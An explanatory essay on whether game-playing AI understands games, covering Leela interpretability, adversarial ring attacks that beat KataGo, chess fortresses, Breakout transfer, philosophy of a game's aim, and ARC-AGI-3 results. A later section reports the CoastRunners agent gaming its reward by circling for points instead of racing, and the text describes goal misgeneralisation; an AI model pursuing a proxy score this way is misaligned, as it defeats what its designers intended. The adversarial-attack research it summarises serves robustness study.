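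Four people are too few to measure how well this kind of teaching works. But the result is very different from the Toronto games, in which two masters wanted to know the ideas behind a perfect table and nobody could tell them. AlphaZero couldn't explain its ideas either, but the researchers could use its internal activity to pick out positions that shared an idea, and the grandmasters could work out the idea from those positions.

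### Looking ahead without a search

The Leela chess network plays very well without a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that in some positions the network works out future moves while computing its answer, rather than judging the position only by its general appearance.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses positions chosen so that general appearance would not be enough to find the best move. From 900,000 puzzles, it keeps about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. A player who doesn't foresee the rook move has no reason to give up the knight.

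The network has a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could test whether the numbers for h4 mattered before any piece had moved there. Their method, activation patching, works as follows:

1. They run the network on the puzzle and save its internal activity.
2. They make a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece. They choose a change that greatly affects Leela's choice of move but hardly affects the weaker network's.
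3. They run the network on the changed position.
4. They run it on the original puzzle again, but at one layer they replace the numbers for a single square with those from the changed position.
5. They measure how much less likely the correct first move has become.

Replacing the numbers for a square should make little difference if they contain nothing the network needs. At the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the square of the first move and the square the researchers had altered, even the most important other square typically had a much smaller effect.

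Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that seems to carry information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. The connection is one number among about 1.5 million of the same kind, and setting it to zero reduced the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe on the trained network predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network.

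The researchers had selected difficult puzzles that Leela got right, so these figures don't show how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, whereas a player who searches compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found evidence that the network considers alternative lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies greatly with the position.

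### Finding the answer and playing something else

A network may find the right move but not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed Leela's activity after each layer to the part of the network that chooses the move, to see which move it would have played if it had stopped at that layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final layer replaced it with a worse one.

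Most of the puzzles that the network failed to solve required a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead was still working much as usual. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved.

The researchers suspected that the later layers favoured safe play. To test this, they altered the network's activity so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original had failed but failed 129 that the original had solved, so the preference for safe play sometimes helped. The researchers had defined threats and king safety by the scoring formulas of an older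 version of Stockfish. Changing the network's preference for them changed its moves, which provides some of the causal evidence that was missing for AlphaZero.

The forgotten puzzles show that a network can contain the solution and still choose the wrong move, so a wrong move doesn't prove that the network lacked the solution. In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, the network estimated a better result from the position after the correct move than from the position after the move it chose. A person who noticed this conflict would think again, but the network has no step for comparing the two estimates. The complete Leela engine adds a search that does compare them, and it recovers the solution if it searches for long enough.

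### From representation to grasp

This evidence is relevant if "understanding" a game means having an internal grasp of it that explains the performance. Interventions on Othello-GPT and Leela show that the networks' moves depend on internal records of the present board or of future moves. That is much more than anyone could learn from the networks' results alone. If a symbol's meaning is its functional role, these records are good candidates for symbols that mean something to the network. The evidence doesn't show that either network is conscious of a position, and none of the experiments was designed to test that.

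Someone could still object that representing something is not the same as understanding it. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room gets warmer, so its shape represents the temperature. Bending it further by hand turns the heating off. The strip would therefore pass both a probe and an intervention test, but few people would say that a thermostat understands temperature.

Othello-GPT's record is clearly richer than a thermostat's. It has a part for each square, the parts combine in an enormous number of ways, and the network can find the legal moves for combinations that no game could produce. This weakens the comparison but doesn't fully answer the objection, because grasping something also seems to involve being able to use it for new purposes. Cummins similarly requires that a belief be available as a premise in reasoning. The experiments with arbitrary labels come close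 to testing for this, and the Othello networks did badly on them. A language model that can discuss the position as well as play from it might do better, provided that it uses the same internal record for both.

What a network represents also depends on what its training requires. The best-tested version of Othello-GPT learned from games in which both sides moved at random, so its training didn't require it to record who was winning. Its internal representation of the board is evidence that a network can learn positions and something like the rules from bare lists of moves, but it doesn't show whether a network grasps the aim of a game.

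## What the failures of strong programs show

A network's internal record of the board can guide good moves in nearly every position and still be wrong in an unusual one. Programs that can beat any human sometimes lose in ways a beginner would avoid, and critics have taken these losses as proof that the programs never understood the game.

### The argument from mistakes

The critics' argument has three steps:

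1. Anyone who understands a game avoids certain mistakes in it.
2. Some very strong programs make those mistakes.
3. So those programs do not understand the game.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so whether the argument succeeds depends on which mistakes the first premise covers. It could cover mistakes that a player keeps making even with plenty of time to think, and that anyone who knows the rules and a few of their simple consequences can avoid. It can't cover all mistakes, because grandmasters blunder, and then only tablebases would understand chess. Limiting it to "mistakes that reveal a lack of understanding" would assume what the argument is supposed to prove.

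These mistakes are mostly about positions, such as whether a group of stones is safe, so they provide little evidence about whether a program understands that Go is a game.

### Rings of stones in Go

The best-known case is KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, which learned mainly from games against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to beat it almost every time by exploiting a mistake it makes about capture.

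Go players put stones on the points where the lines of the board cross. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a chain and share their liberties. The opponent captures the whole chain by occupying its last liberty, and the stones are removed from the board. A chain is alive if the opponent can never capture it. A chain usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties and would capture nothing.

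Suppose Black has eight stones in a ring around one empty point in the middle of the board. The ring has thirteen liberties, twelve outside and one inside. White can capture all eight stones by filling the twelve outer points first and the middle point last. A beginner can work this out by counting. In the games that KataGo lost, the ring was much larger and had enemy stones inside it as well as around it, but the same rules applied. KataGo built the ring, let its opponent fill the liberties and lost the whole chain.

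The opponent was a network that Wang and colleagues had trained to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check what KataGo's network would do in any position. An earlier version won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, so the researchers blocked that trick and trained again. The new network then learned the ring, with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

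With 4,096 passes of its search per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games to this network. With 10 million passes, which take over an hour per move on a very good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

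The attacking network beats a program that beats professionals, but it plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. Its record is another reason not to treat wins as proof of understanding.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way.

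### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. KataGo learned to beat the original attack, but Wang and colleagues trained their attacking network further, and it began beating KataGo again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to later versions of KataGo. The team also trained its own version through nine rounds, in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the attacker.

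| Version of KataGo | Attack | Search passes per move | Games KataGo lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | Original ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, retrained | Original ring | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023, retrained | Adapted ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, retrained | Adapted ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Adapted ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
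| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New ring | 512 | 81% |

Some of these percentages come from only 40 or 50 games. But the retrained versions generally learned to beat the attacks they had met and then lost to new ones, most of which again used a ring. The rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them. These differences are slight to a person, who can deal with one ring about as easily as another. The new ring in the last row came from an attacker trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the version it beat.

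In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. It can't, because Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier position. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under that rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo's network combines information from neighbouring points step by step, which might make it hard to follow a chain all the way round. They trained a different kind of network, a vision transformer, to professional level, but ring attacks beat it too. They suspect the cause is the training instead. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent that plays the same way, so if neither side can carry out a ring attack, neither learns to defend against it.

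Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but at the 26th a few groups of numbers differed sharply. Retraining on ring positions had changed the same groups. The retraining looks more like a repair to one part of the network than like learning to count liberties, though the researchers present the finding only as a starting point for further work.

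### Penrose's blocked positions

The physicist Roger Penrose had used a similar argument about chess long before. His 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind* tries to show that human insight can reach conclusions that no computation can. One of its examples, discussed in *Computer Judgment* (Whittington, 1995), is a chess position in which White has only a king and an unbroken wall of pawns against two rooks and a bishop. White can draw by moving the king around behind the wall. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, instead captured a rook with a pawn, which opened the wall and lost the game.

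Chess players call such a defence a fortress. In 2017 the Penrose Institute published a new fortress as a puzzle, and ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* reports that the institute hoped to scan the brains of people who solved it quickly. White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. By the usual piece values, Black's extra material is worth 29 pawns.

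It is White's move, and the position is a draw. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are jammed together and can't move. Black's three bishops can move, but only on dark squares, and White's king and pawns all stand on light squares. If White moves only the king, and only diagonally, it stays on light squares and Black can never give check or capture anything. After fifty moves each without a capture or a pawn move, White can claim a draw. White can lose only by letting Black's trapped pieces out, either by capturing one of the rooks or by advancing the pawn on c6.

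Penrose said that a chess computer "just assumes a black win because of the number of pieces". Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) quotes this along with a claim that the puzzle needs more calculation than any supercomputer could do. That claim is true only of a crude method. With four king moves and about twenty bishop moves to choose from each time, there are roughly $80^{50}$, or $10^{95}$, ways to play fifty moves each. But the same arrangements of pieces keep coming back. If White's king stays on the 32 light squares and the bishops on the 32 dark ones, the number of arrangements is at most

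$$32\times\binom{32}{3}=158{,}720.$$

A program that examined each arrangement once could prove the draw almost immediately. Muller wrote in *Penrose Puzzle*, a thread on a chess programmers' forum, that a hobbyist's circuit board could solve the puzzle with suitable software, and he was probably right. He added that chess engines aren't developed to understand chess. His reply refutes Penrose's general conclusion about computers, but it doesn't settle whether a particular engine understands the position.

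A wrong judgement doesn't always lead to a wrong move, either. Evert, in the same thread, points out that an engine may fail to recognize a fortress and still defend it correctly, because moves that break it usually lose quickly. In the 2017 position, an engine that scores the position as lost will probably keep moving its king, since the alternatives are worse. He adds that programmers hadn't fixed the problem because checking for fortresses throughout the search would slow the engine down and make it lose more games than it saved.

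### How engines judge fortresses now

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested AlphaZero and other engines on 53 positions, including a second puzzle by Penrose and many variations on both puzzles. Each program estimated the result after a search and passed if its estimate was close enough to the true result. The researchers also retrained AlphaZero by starting half of its practice games from puzzle positions, without giving it the answers.

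| Practice positions | Test positions | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 53 | 3.64% |
| All 53 | The same 53 | 96.23% |
| 36 chosen at random | The other 17 | 88.24% |
| All except the 2017 puzzle and its variations | The 2017 puzzle and its variations (17) | 11.76% |

The paper's appendix gives 40.88 per cent for AlphaZero without the extra practice and doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear how badly the program did at the start. The last two rows are more informative. AlphaZero could judge some variations of a puzzle after practising on others, but when it had practised only on other blocked positions, it judged just two of the puzzle's 17 variations correctly. A person who saw why one fortress holds would check whether anything could get through the next one. AlphaZero seems to have learned that certain fortresses hold without learning to make this check, although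 variations on a single puzzle are a narrow test.

Stockfish shows a similar pattern. An online version recognized the draw when Zahavy and colleagues left only one bishop in the 2017 position, but not with two. The number of bishops makes no difference to a person who has noticed the colours of the squares. Stockfish 15, at full strength and with 20 minutes per position, judged 56.6 per cent of the set correctly. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses, judged 58.5 per cent correctly.

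Newer networks can do better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a position from a game between Stockfish and the Leela engine, in which Leela was building a fortress. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and judged itself seven pawns ahead. Its score stayed above three pawns for over 100 moves, which usually means a better than 99 per cent chance of winning, but the game was a draw. The paper's own network, without any search, gave a 76.3 per cent chance of a draw and chose the only move that saved the game. Monroe and Chalmers picked the position to illustrate the network's strengths, so it doesn't show how often the network gets fortresses right.

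In another case from April 2025, reported in The Spectator's *Man and machine*, Leela gave up its queen to set up a fortress, a position that Stockfish's pieces couldn't enter, while Stockfish's evaluation showed it almost certainly winning. Stockfish still won the match. Each engine has weaknesses that the other lacks. *Chess AI* (2021) found that Stockfish solved Plaskett's puzzle, a notoriously difficult chess problem, much more efficiently than Leela did. By the argument from mistakes, Leela might understand fortresses and Stockfish might not, but neither result would settle whether either engine understands chess.

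### Breakout with the paddle moved

Early video-game agents failed after much smaller changes. *Schema Networks* (2017) tested an agent trained with A3C, another reward-based method, on Breakout, the brick-breaking game that DeepMind's DQN had learned. The researchers shifted the paddle that hits the ball, put a wall in the middle of the screen, or gave the agent balls to juggle. Even shifting the paddle made the agent play worse. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), an A3C agent scored over 400 points in ordinary Breakout but never more than 3 in altered versions.

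*Schema Networks* concluded that the agent had not learned that its actions move the paddle and that the paddle moves the ball. The paper's own system learned such causes and effects explicitly, and did better than the A3C agent on every variation. A later agent of the same type, in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), kept about the same average score when the researchers added a second ball. But it was given the type of object each pixel belonged to, which an ordinary agent has to discover for itself.

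Some failures were only partial. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) trained separate agents on different versions of Breakout and tested each agent on the other versions. Depending on the pair of versions, an agent scored from about 1 per cent to over 90 per cent as much as the agent trained on the version being tested.

All these agents had trained on one version of one game, and nothing in that training rewarded them for distinguishing the paddle from its usual place on the screen. The results therefore provide little evidence about systems trained on many games.

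### Search, training or a missing concept

Some mistakes come from too little search. Before a game in the 2004 world championship, Vladimir Kramnik relied on an engine evaluation that showed him winning. According to Zahavy and colleagues, his opponent, Peter Leko, let his own engine calculate for longer and found that he could checkmate Kramnik first. A longer search was enough to correct the mistake, so we don't need to assume that Kramnik's engine lacked a concept.

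The KataGo and fortress cases are different. KataGo's loss rate fell from 97 to 72 per cent when it searched more than two thousand times as much. Stockfish 15 judged 42.3 per cent of Zahavy and colleagues' positions correctly in two minutes and 56.6 per cent in 20. A person needs hardly any search in either case, because counting liberties or noticing the colour of a square replaces calculating a great many moves.

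Gaps in training explain how the mistakes arose. Dangerous rings were rare in KataGo's training, fortresses were rare in AlphaZero's, and shifted paddles were absent from the Breakout agents'. Such a gap can leave a program without a concept, just as a student may not understand fractions because he missed the lesson. How well further training generalizes helps show whether the concept was missing. KataGo had to learn to handle rings more or less one type at a time. If a few examples had taught it to handle all rings, it would have had almost everything it needed beforehand. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent ring shapes, which human amateurs easily learn to recognize.

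Still, KataGo has some concept of capture, since it captures and saves groups correctly in almost every game it plays, and does so better than any professional. It lacks the general rule that would cover ring-shaped groups like any others. It apparently judges whether a group is safe by signs that work for most shapes but fail for rings.

People disagree about how much this matters. In the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, one participant thinks that programmers could easily fix Stockfish's trouble with fortresses while losing only a little strength. Another agrees but thinks the deeper flaw is that Stockfish judges a position piece by piece, whereas people take it in as a whole. Crystal is some evidence for the second view, since it misjudged about two fifths of the positions even with its special code.

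### Experts have blind spots too

Human experts make mistakes that a perfect player would find just as absurd. The masters in Toronto who couldn't win with a queen against a rook had believed for years that they knew how. Someone with access to the table could have argued that the masters didn't understand this ending, because anyone who understands it wins it. The masters could fairly have replied that they understood it imperfectly, and a defender of KataGo can say the same about the program's understanding of Go.

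Comparing human and machine mistakes is also partly unfair, because no person has been tested as KataGo was. Its attackers had a copy that never changed in response to its defeats, never tired, and could play any number of games. If someone could copy a grandmaster and train a network against the copy, the network might well find an absurd sequence of moves that won every time.

Losing repeatedly to the same trick doesn't prove that a program lacks understanding either. A chess master who could no longer form new memories after a brain injury might fall into the same trap every morning, but his friends wouldn't conclude that he had never understood chess. KataGo similarly can't learn from its losses during a match, because its network doesn't change.

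The difference between a blind spot and a lack of understanding shows more clearly when someone points out the mistake. A master who fell into a trap would see at once why it works, could explain it, and would recognize the same trap on the other side of the board. A player with a blind spot already knows enough to recognize the mistake once given a hint, while a player who lacks the understanding has to learn each new case separately.

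By this standard, KataGo's trouble with rings looks like a very local lack of understanding. Training helped KataGo as a hint helps a person, but the improvement didn't carry over to slightly different rings. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily tell a novice how to defend against the attack. The novice can use the advice because she already knows that a chain without liberties comes off the board and can see that a ring is a chain like any other. KataGo has no input for such advice, so researchers can test it only by retraining it and looking for another ring that beats it.

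## Knowing what a game is for

KataGo loses to ring attacks because it misjudges which stones are safe. Its critics and defenders both assume that it is trying to win, but it isn't obvious what trying to win means for a program. In *Truth*, Michael Dummett (1959) compared true and false statements with won and lost games. He noticed that someone can describe a game completely in one sense and still leave out what the players are trying to do.

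### What a list of won positions leaves out

Dummett, a British philosopher, imagines a description of a board game that gives the starting position and the legal moves, and labels each final position "win", "lose" or perhaps "draw". A reader who doesn't already know these words can't learn from the description that players try to reach the positions labelled "win". Dummett points out that there could be a variant of chess in which each player tries to be checkmated. The same description would fit both this variant and ordinary chess, although they would be entirely different games.

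When the builders of endgame tablebases mark the checkmate positions, they are only classifying them. They rely on the aim of chess when they work backwards from those positions, because they assume that a player who can force checkmate will want to. For Dummett's variant, they would start from the same checkmates but assume that each player wants to be checkmated. King and queen against king is a win in chess but would normally be a draw in the variant, because the player with the queen can avoid giving checkmate and a king alone can't give it.

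Logicians also use games in which nobody tries to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* explains that they often define an idea by asking which of two imaginary players has a winning strategy, although they could define it without a game, for example as the existence of a proof. The players are only symbols, and the theorems would be true even if nobody wanted to win, but the game seems to make a better definition because it supplies a motive by saying that one of the players "is trying to win". Unlike these imaginary players, a chess engine actually chooses moves.

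### Rules with and without a point

Games can also have rules that don't seem to belong to them. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) gives the example of draughts, where players mark a king by putting one piece on top of another. Most people would say that the game doesn't depend on this and that a painted crown would do as well. He also considers chess players who hide a king in each hand to decide who gets White. Even if the rules required this, it would seem odd to call it part of the king's role. He is inclined to say that a game has "not only rules but also a point".

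His best example is a rule that players must turn each piece round three times before moving it. Anyone who found this rule in a board game would be surprised and look for a reason, such as making players think before they move. If the six-year-old's grandfather introduced it, she might well guess that he wanted her to stop losing her queen.

A program could use its reward to sort rules by their effect on who wins, but this isn't quite Wittgenstein's distinction. Turning the pieces has no effect, and allowing pawns to move backwards would have a large one. A rule that a player loses a rook whenever a fly lands on the board would also affect many results, but chess players would still say it had nothing to do with chess. They know what they enjoy about the game and can see that the rule spoils it. An engine with the fly rule in its code would keep playing and take flies into account when choosing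 its moves.

### Whether a reward supplies the aim

A reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss is, by itself, just another way to classify final positions, with numbers in place of words. Dummett says such a classification leaves out the aim of winning. In training, that aim comes from the procedure that makes moves more likely when they lead to the higher number. The procedure could just as easily be reversed to make moves more likely when they lead to the lower one.

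The reward and the training procedure together supply much of what was missing. The trained program plays toward checkmate from millions of different positions and finds another way when its opponent blocks the first. Someone who knew chess only from Dummett's description could watch the program play and learn which final positions players try to reach.

The program may still learn a different aim from the one its designers intended. Suppose designers reward an agent for reaching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. An agent that has learned to run to the right will collect the same reward as one that has learned to look for coins, so the designers can only tell the two apart by moving the coin.

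Even when a program learns exactly what its reward measures, a small change in the reward can give it a different aim. In Go, White usually gets six and a half or seven and a half extra points for moving second, so games can't be drawn and the narrowest possible win is by half a point. Suppose a program can choose between a safe move, which wins by half a point with probability 0.99, and an ambitious move, which wins by twenty points with probability 0.95. With a reward of +1 or −1, the expected rewards are

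$$0.99-0.01=0.98\quad\text{(safe)},\qquad 0.95-0.05=0.90\quad\text{(ambitious)}.$$

The program plays the safe move. If the reward is the margin in points instead, and a loss after either move would be by twenty points, the expected rewards are

$$0.99\times0.5-0.01\times20=0.295,\qquad 0.95\times20-0.05\times20=18.$$

Now it plays the ambitious move. That move also scores higher, by 0.990 to 0.981, under a reward that combines the two, giving +1 or −1 for the result and adding or subtracting only 0.005 for each point of the margin.

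This is why a program trained only to win gives up points when it is ahead. Its training rewards a win by twenty points no more than a win by half a point, so it will sacrifice several points for any move that makes the win slightly more certain. When nearly every move wins, the differences between moves may be smaller than the errors in the program's estimates, and it may give away points without improving its chances. The margin doesn't matter under the rules, and professionals who are ahead also play safe, though a spectator who thinks that Go is about surrounding as much as possible will take this for weak play. But a professional can change her aim if she hears that the club is giving a prize for the biggest win, while a network trained only on wins and losses would need new training, or at least new code.

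### The boat that didn't race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The post, as copied in the AI Incident Database, gives the goal "as understood by most humans" as finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. According to DeepMind (2020), the boat went in circles and hit the same green blocks over and over again.

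The agent had a score to increase, and it increased it. It had no instructions that it could have misunderstood. A child playing CoastRunners can see the same score, but she also sees boats setting off together along a course, and she already knows what a race is. She might discover the circling trick herself and use it to raise her score, but she would know that she had stopped racing.

### Three ways to stand towards an aim

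The CoastRunners agent was very good at pursuing an aim, but pursuing an aim is different from knowing what it is. The operator of Turing's paper machine pursues checkmate by following instructions and may not know that there is a game. Someone who has read the rules of chess but never played knows the aim without pursuing it.

Knowing the aim of a game is different from knowing why anyone would want to achieve it. Someone who has watched cricket with her family for forty summers may know exactly when a side has won and still not understand why the players care. She could understand this without coming to care herself, by seeing what they get out of the game, such as the contest, the company or an afternoon away from home.

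Engines and self-play networks play to win as well as any player ever has. But their designers specified what counts as a win, so their results can't show whether they could have discovered it themselves. Researchers can test that only with a game whose aim the player doesn't know at the start.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a set of 135 such games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until she acts. The designers avoided numbers, letters, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals.

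An invented game in this style might show a grey block, some walls, a yellow square with a gap in one side and a bar at the top. The player presses a key, and the block moves while the bar gets shorter. She guesses that the bar limits her moves and that the block belongs in the gap. When she moves it there, a new level appears, so she knows she was right. The next level might have two blocks and one gap.

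The first level of each game is deliberately easy. In one game, ls20, which gives the player three lives, someone pressing keys at random would complete the first level about once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new elements, and the designers generally rejected a level if random play solved it more than once in 10,000 attempts.

A language model receives a short prompt that begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." This reverses Dummett's example, in which a reader knows which final positions are labeled "win" but not that players try to reach them. The prompt gives the model the goal of winning without specifying which positions count as a win. Because the prompt also identifies the activity as a game, the test can't show whether the model would have recognized that on its own.

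The ARC Prize Foundation tested each candidate game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed every level on their first attempt. This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve all of the games. Many individual attempts failed, and half of the successful ones took 8.1 minutes or less.

The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

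$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\qquad(a\ge h),$$

with a little extra credit for using fewer actions than the person. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total. A model that completes all five in twice as many actions as people need scores 25 per cent. One that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 20 per cent. The first has evidently worked out the aim and the second may not have, but their scores are nearly the same.

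### What the scores of 2026 mean

When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, the leading models could hardly play them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent, on the 55 unpublished games the foundation uses to test such models. The foundation later reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and that GPT-6 Astra had two results on 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

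The two Astra results come from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and is the one the foundation uses for comparisons. It scored 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's record of earlier turns. Both results are from the same day, so the difference doesn't reflect progress over time.

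Memory seems to matter a great deal. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so a record of all the earlier screens soon becomes too long for a model to handle. A model that loses track of what a key did has to try it again, which lowers its score even if it worked out the aim long ago. Low scores from early 2026 also had more than one possible cause. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University, so it could evidently read the screen. On another public game, it scored zero both with and without the harness.

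A player can also reach the winning position without knowing beforehand what it is. The foundation held a competition with an early version of the games in 2025, and the winning program trained a network to predict which actions would change the screen. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58 per cent. The foundation says the two best entries explored as much as possible to find a win by chance. Counting actions was meant to expose this kind of play, and a program that scores 99.9 per cent can have done very little of it. A player that needs no more actions than a person in dozens of unfamiliar games must be quickly finding out what counts as winning and then using that knowledge.

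Training might explain some of Astra's success. ARC Prize Foundation believes that the leading models were trained on a lot of material from its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' colour code although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. For this reason, the foundation made the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones. But a model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles still has to work out the aim of a new one. People who have played video games since childhood have had the same kind of practice, and we don't usually say that they only appear to know what they are trying to do.

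More recent work looks at how players find the aim. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) records what people say as they play ARC-AGI-3 games and compares this with records of language models' play, with notes on what each action was for and when the player's idea of the game changed. Such notes can show when a player settled on an aim, which a count of actions can't. For *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovering the rules of text games, researchers also imitated five ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. They left these out of the benchmark and used them to check roughly how much of the difficulty comes from seeing and spatial reasoning. *VISTA* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a visual harness for the 25 public games. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't accept scores on these games as a measure of progress, because designers can study them in advance.

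### Whether a new game is fair

A model may work out that the aim of an ARC-AGI-3 game is to put a grey block in a gap without knowing why anyone would want to do that. The evidence on this comes from studies that ask models to judge games instead of playing them. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 121 board games, mostly new variants of noughts and crosses. More than 450 people judged the games before playing them, which produced about 20 answers per question for each game. The researchers gave language models nearly the same instructions and asked them each question 20 times.

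To measure fairness, they asked how likely a draw was and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw, assuming that both players play reasonably. If these probabilities are $d$ and $w$, the game's expected result for the first player is

$$(1-d)(2w-1),$$

which is 0 for a fair game, 1 for a certain win and −1 for a certain loss. In one of the games, on a five-by-five board, the first player needs three pieces in a row and the second needs only two. The second player can always win on her second turn. Her first piece has at least three neighbouring squares, and the first player's two pieces can't fill them all. So the result is −1.

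For 78 of the games, the researchers could calculate or estimate the result of perfect play, and they compared it with the average judgement of people and of each model. The table's middle column gives the share of the differences between games that the judgements account for, and the last column shows how often a judgement was within 0.5 of the result of perfect play.

| Who judged | Differences accounted for | Close to the perfect result |
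|---|---|---|
| People | 62% | 69% |
| GPT-4, answering at once | 31% | 60% |
| o1 | 50% | 72% |
| o3 | 71% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 88% |
| Search program | 89% | 91% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 came closest to perfect play among the language models, but o3, an earlier model, agreed better with people. GPT-5 isn't necessarily wrong where it disagrees with them. If the first player can force a win in fifteen moves that no beginner would find, the game is unfair in theory but fair between two beginners. The question was about "reasonable" play, which could mean either. Collins and colleagues found it easier to get o3 to answer like a perfect player than to get GPT-5 to answer like a novice.

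The search program judges fairness by playing each game against itself and counting the results. Its figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the researchers used the same kind of program to estimate some of the results of perfect play. Still, a program can evidently judge fairness in this sense without knowing why people object to unfair games. The five-by-five game has clear rules and a clear aim, and an engine could play it perfectly forever. People who read its rules would soon wonder what the point was, and might suspect a misprint in them.

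### Whether it would be fun

Fun is closer to the reason people play. Collins and colleagues also asked people and models to rate how fun each game would be, from 0 to 100, and let them define fun for themselves. Models that answered without reasoning first matched people's ratings poorly. Models that reasoned first did better, but they didn't improve steadily from older to newer models. People also disagreed with one another. For some games, their ratings split into a high group and a low group, and most models failed to reproduce that split.

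The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they reached their ratings. The models whose reasoning Collins and colleagues could examine nearly always mentioned challenge and depth of strategy. They differed more over balance, which came up in 47.5 per cent of Llama 3.1's answers and 86.2 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. More than 90 per cent of the reasoning that the researchers analysed by method included comparisons with familiar games, such as noughts and crosses, but only about 11 to 41 per cent, depending on the model, included an attempt to imagine the game being played. The models generally reasoned much less about fun than about fairness, although fun seems harder to judge. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

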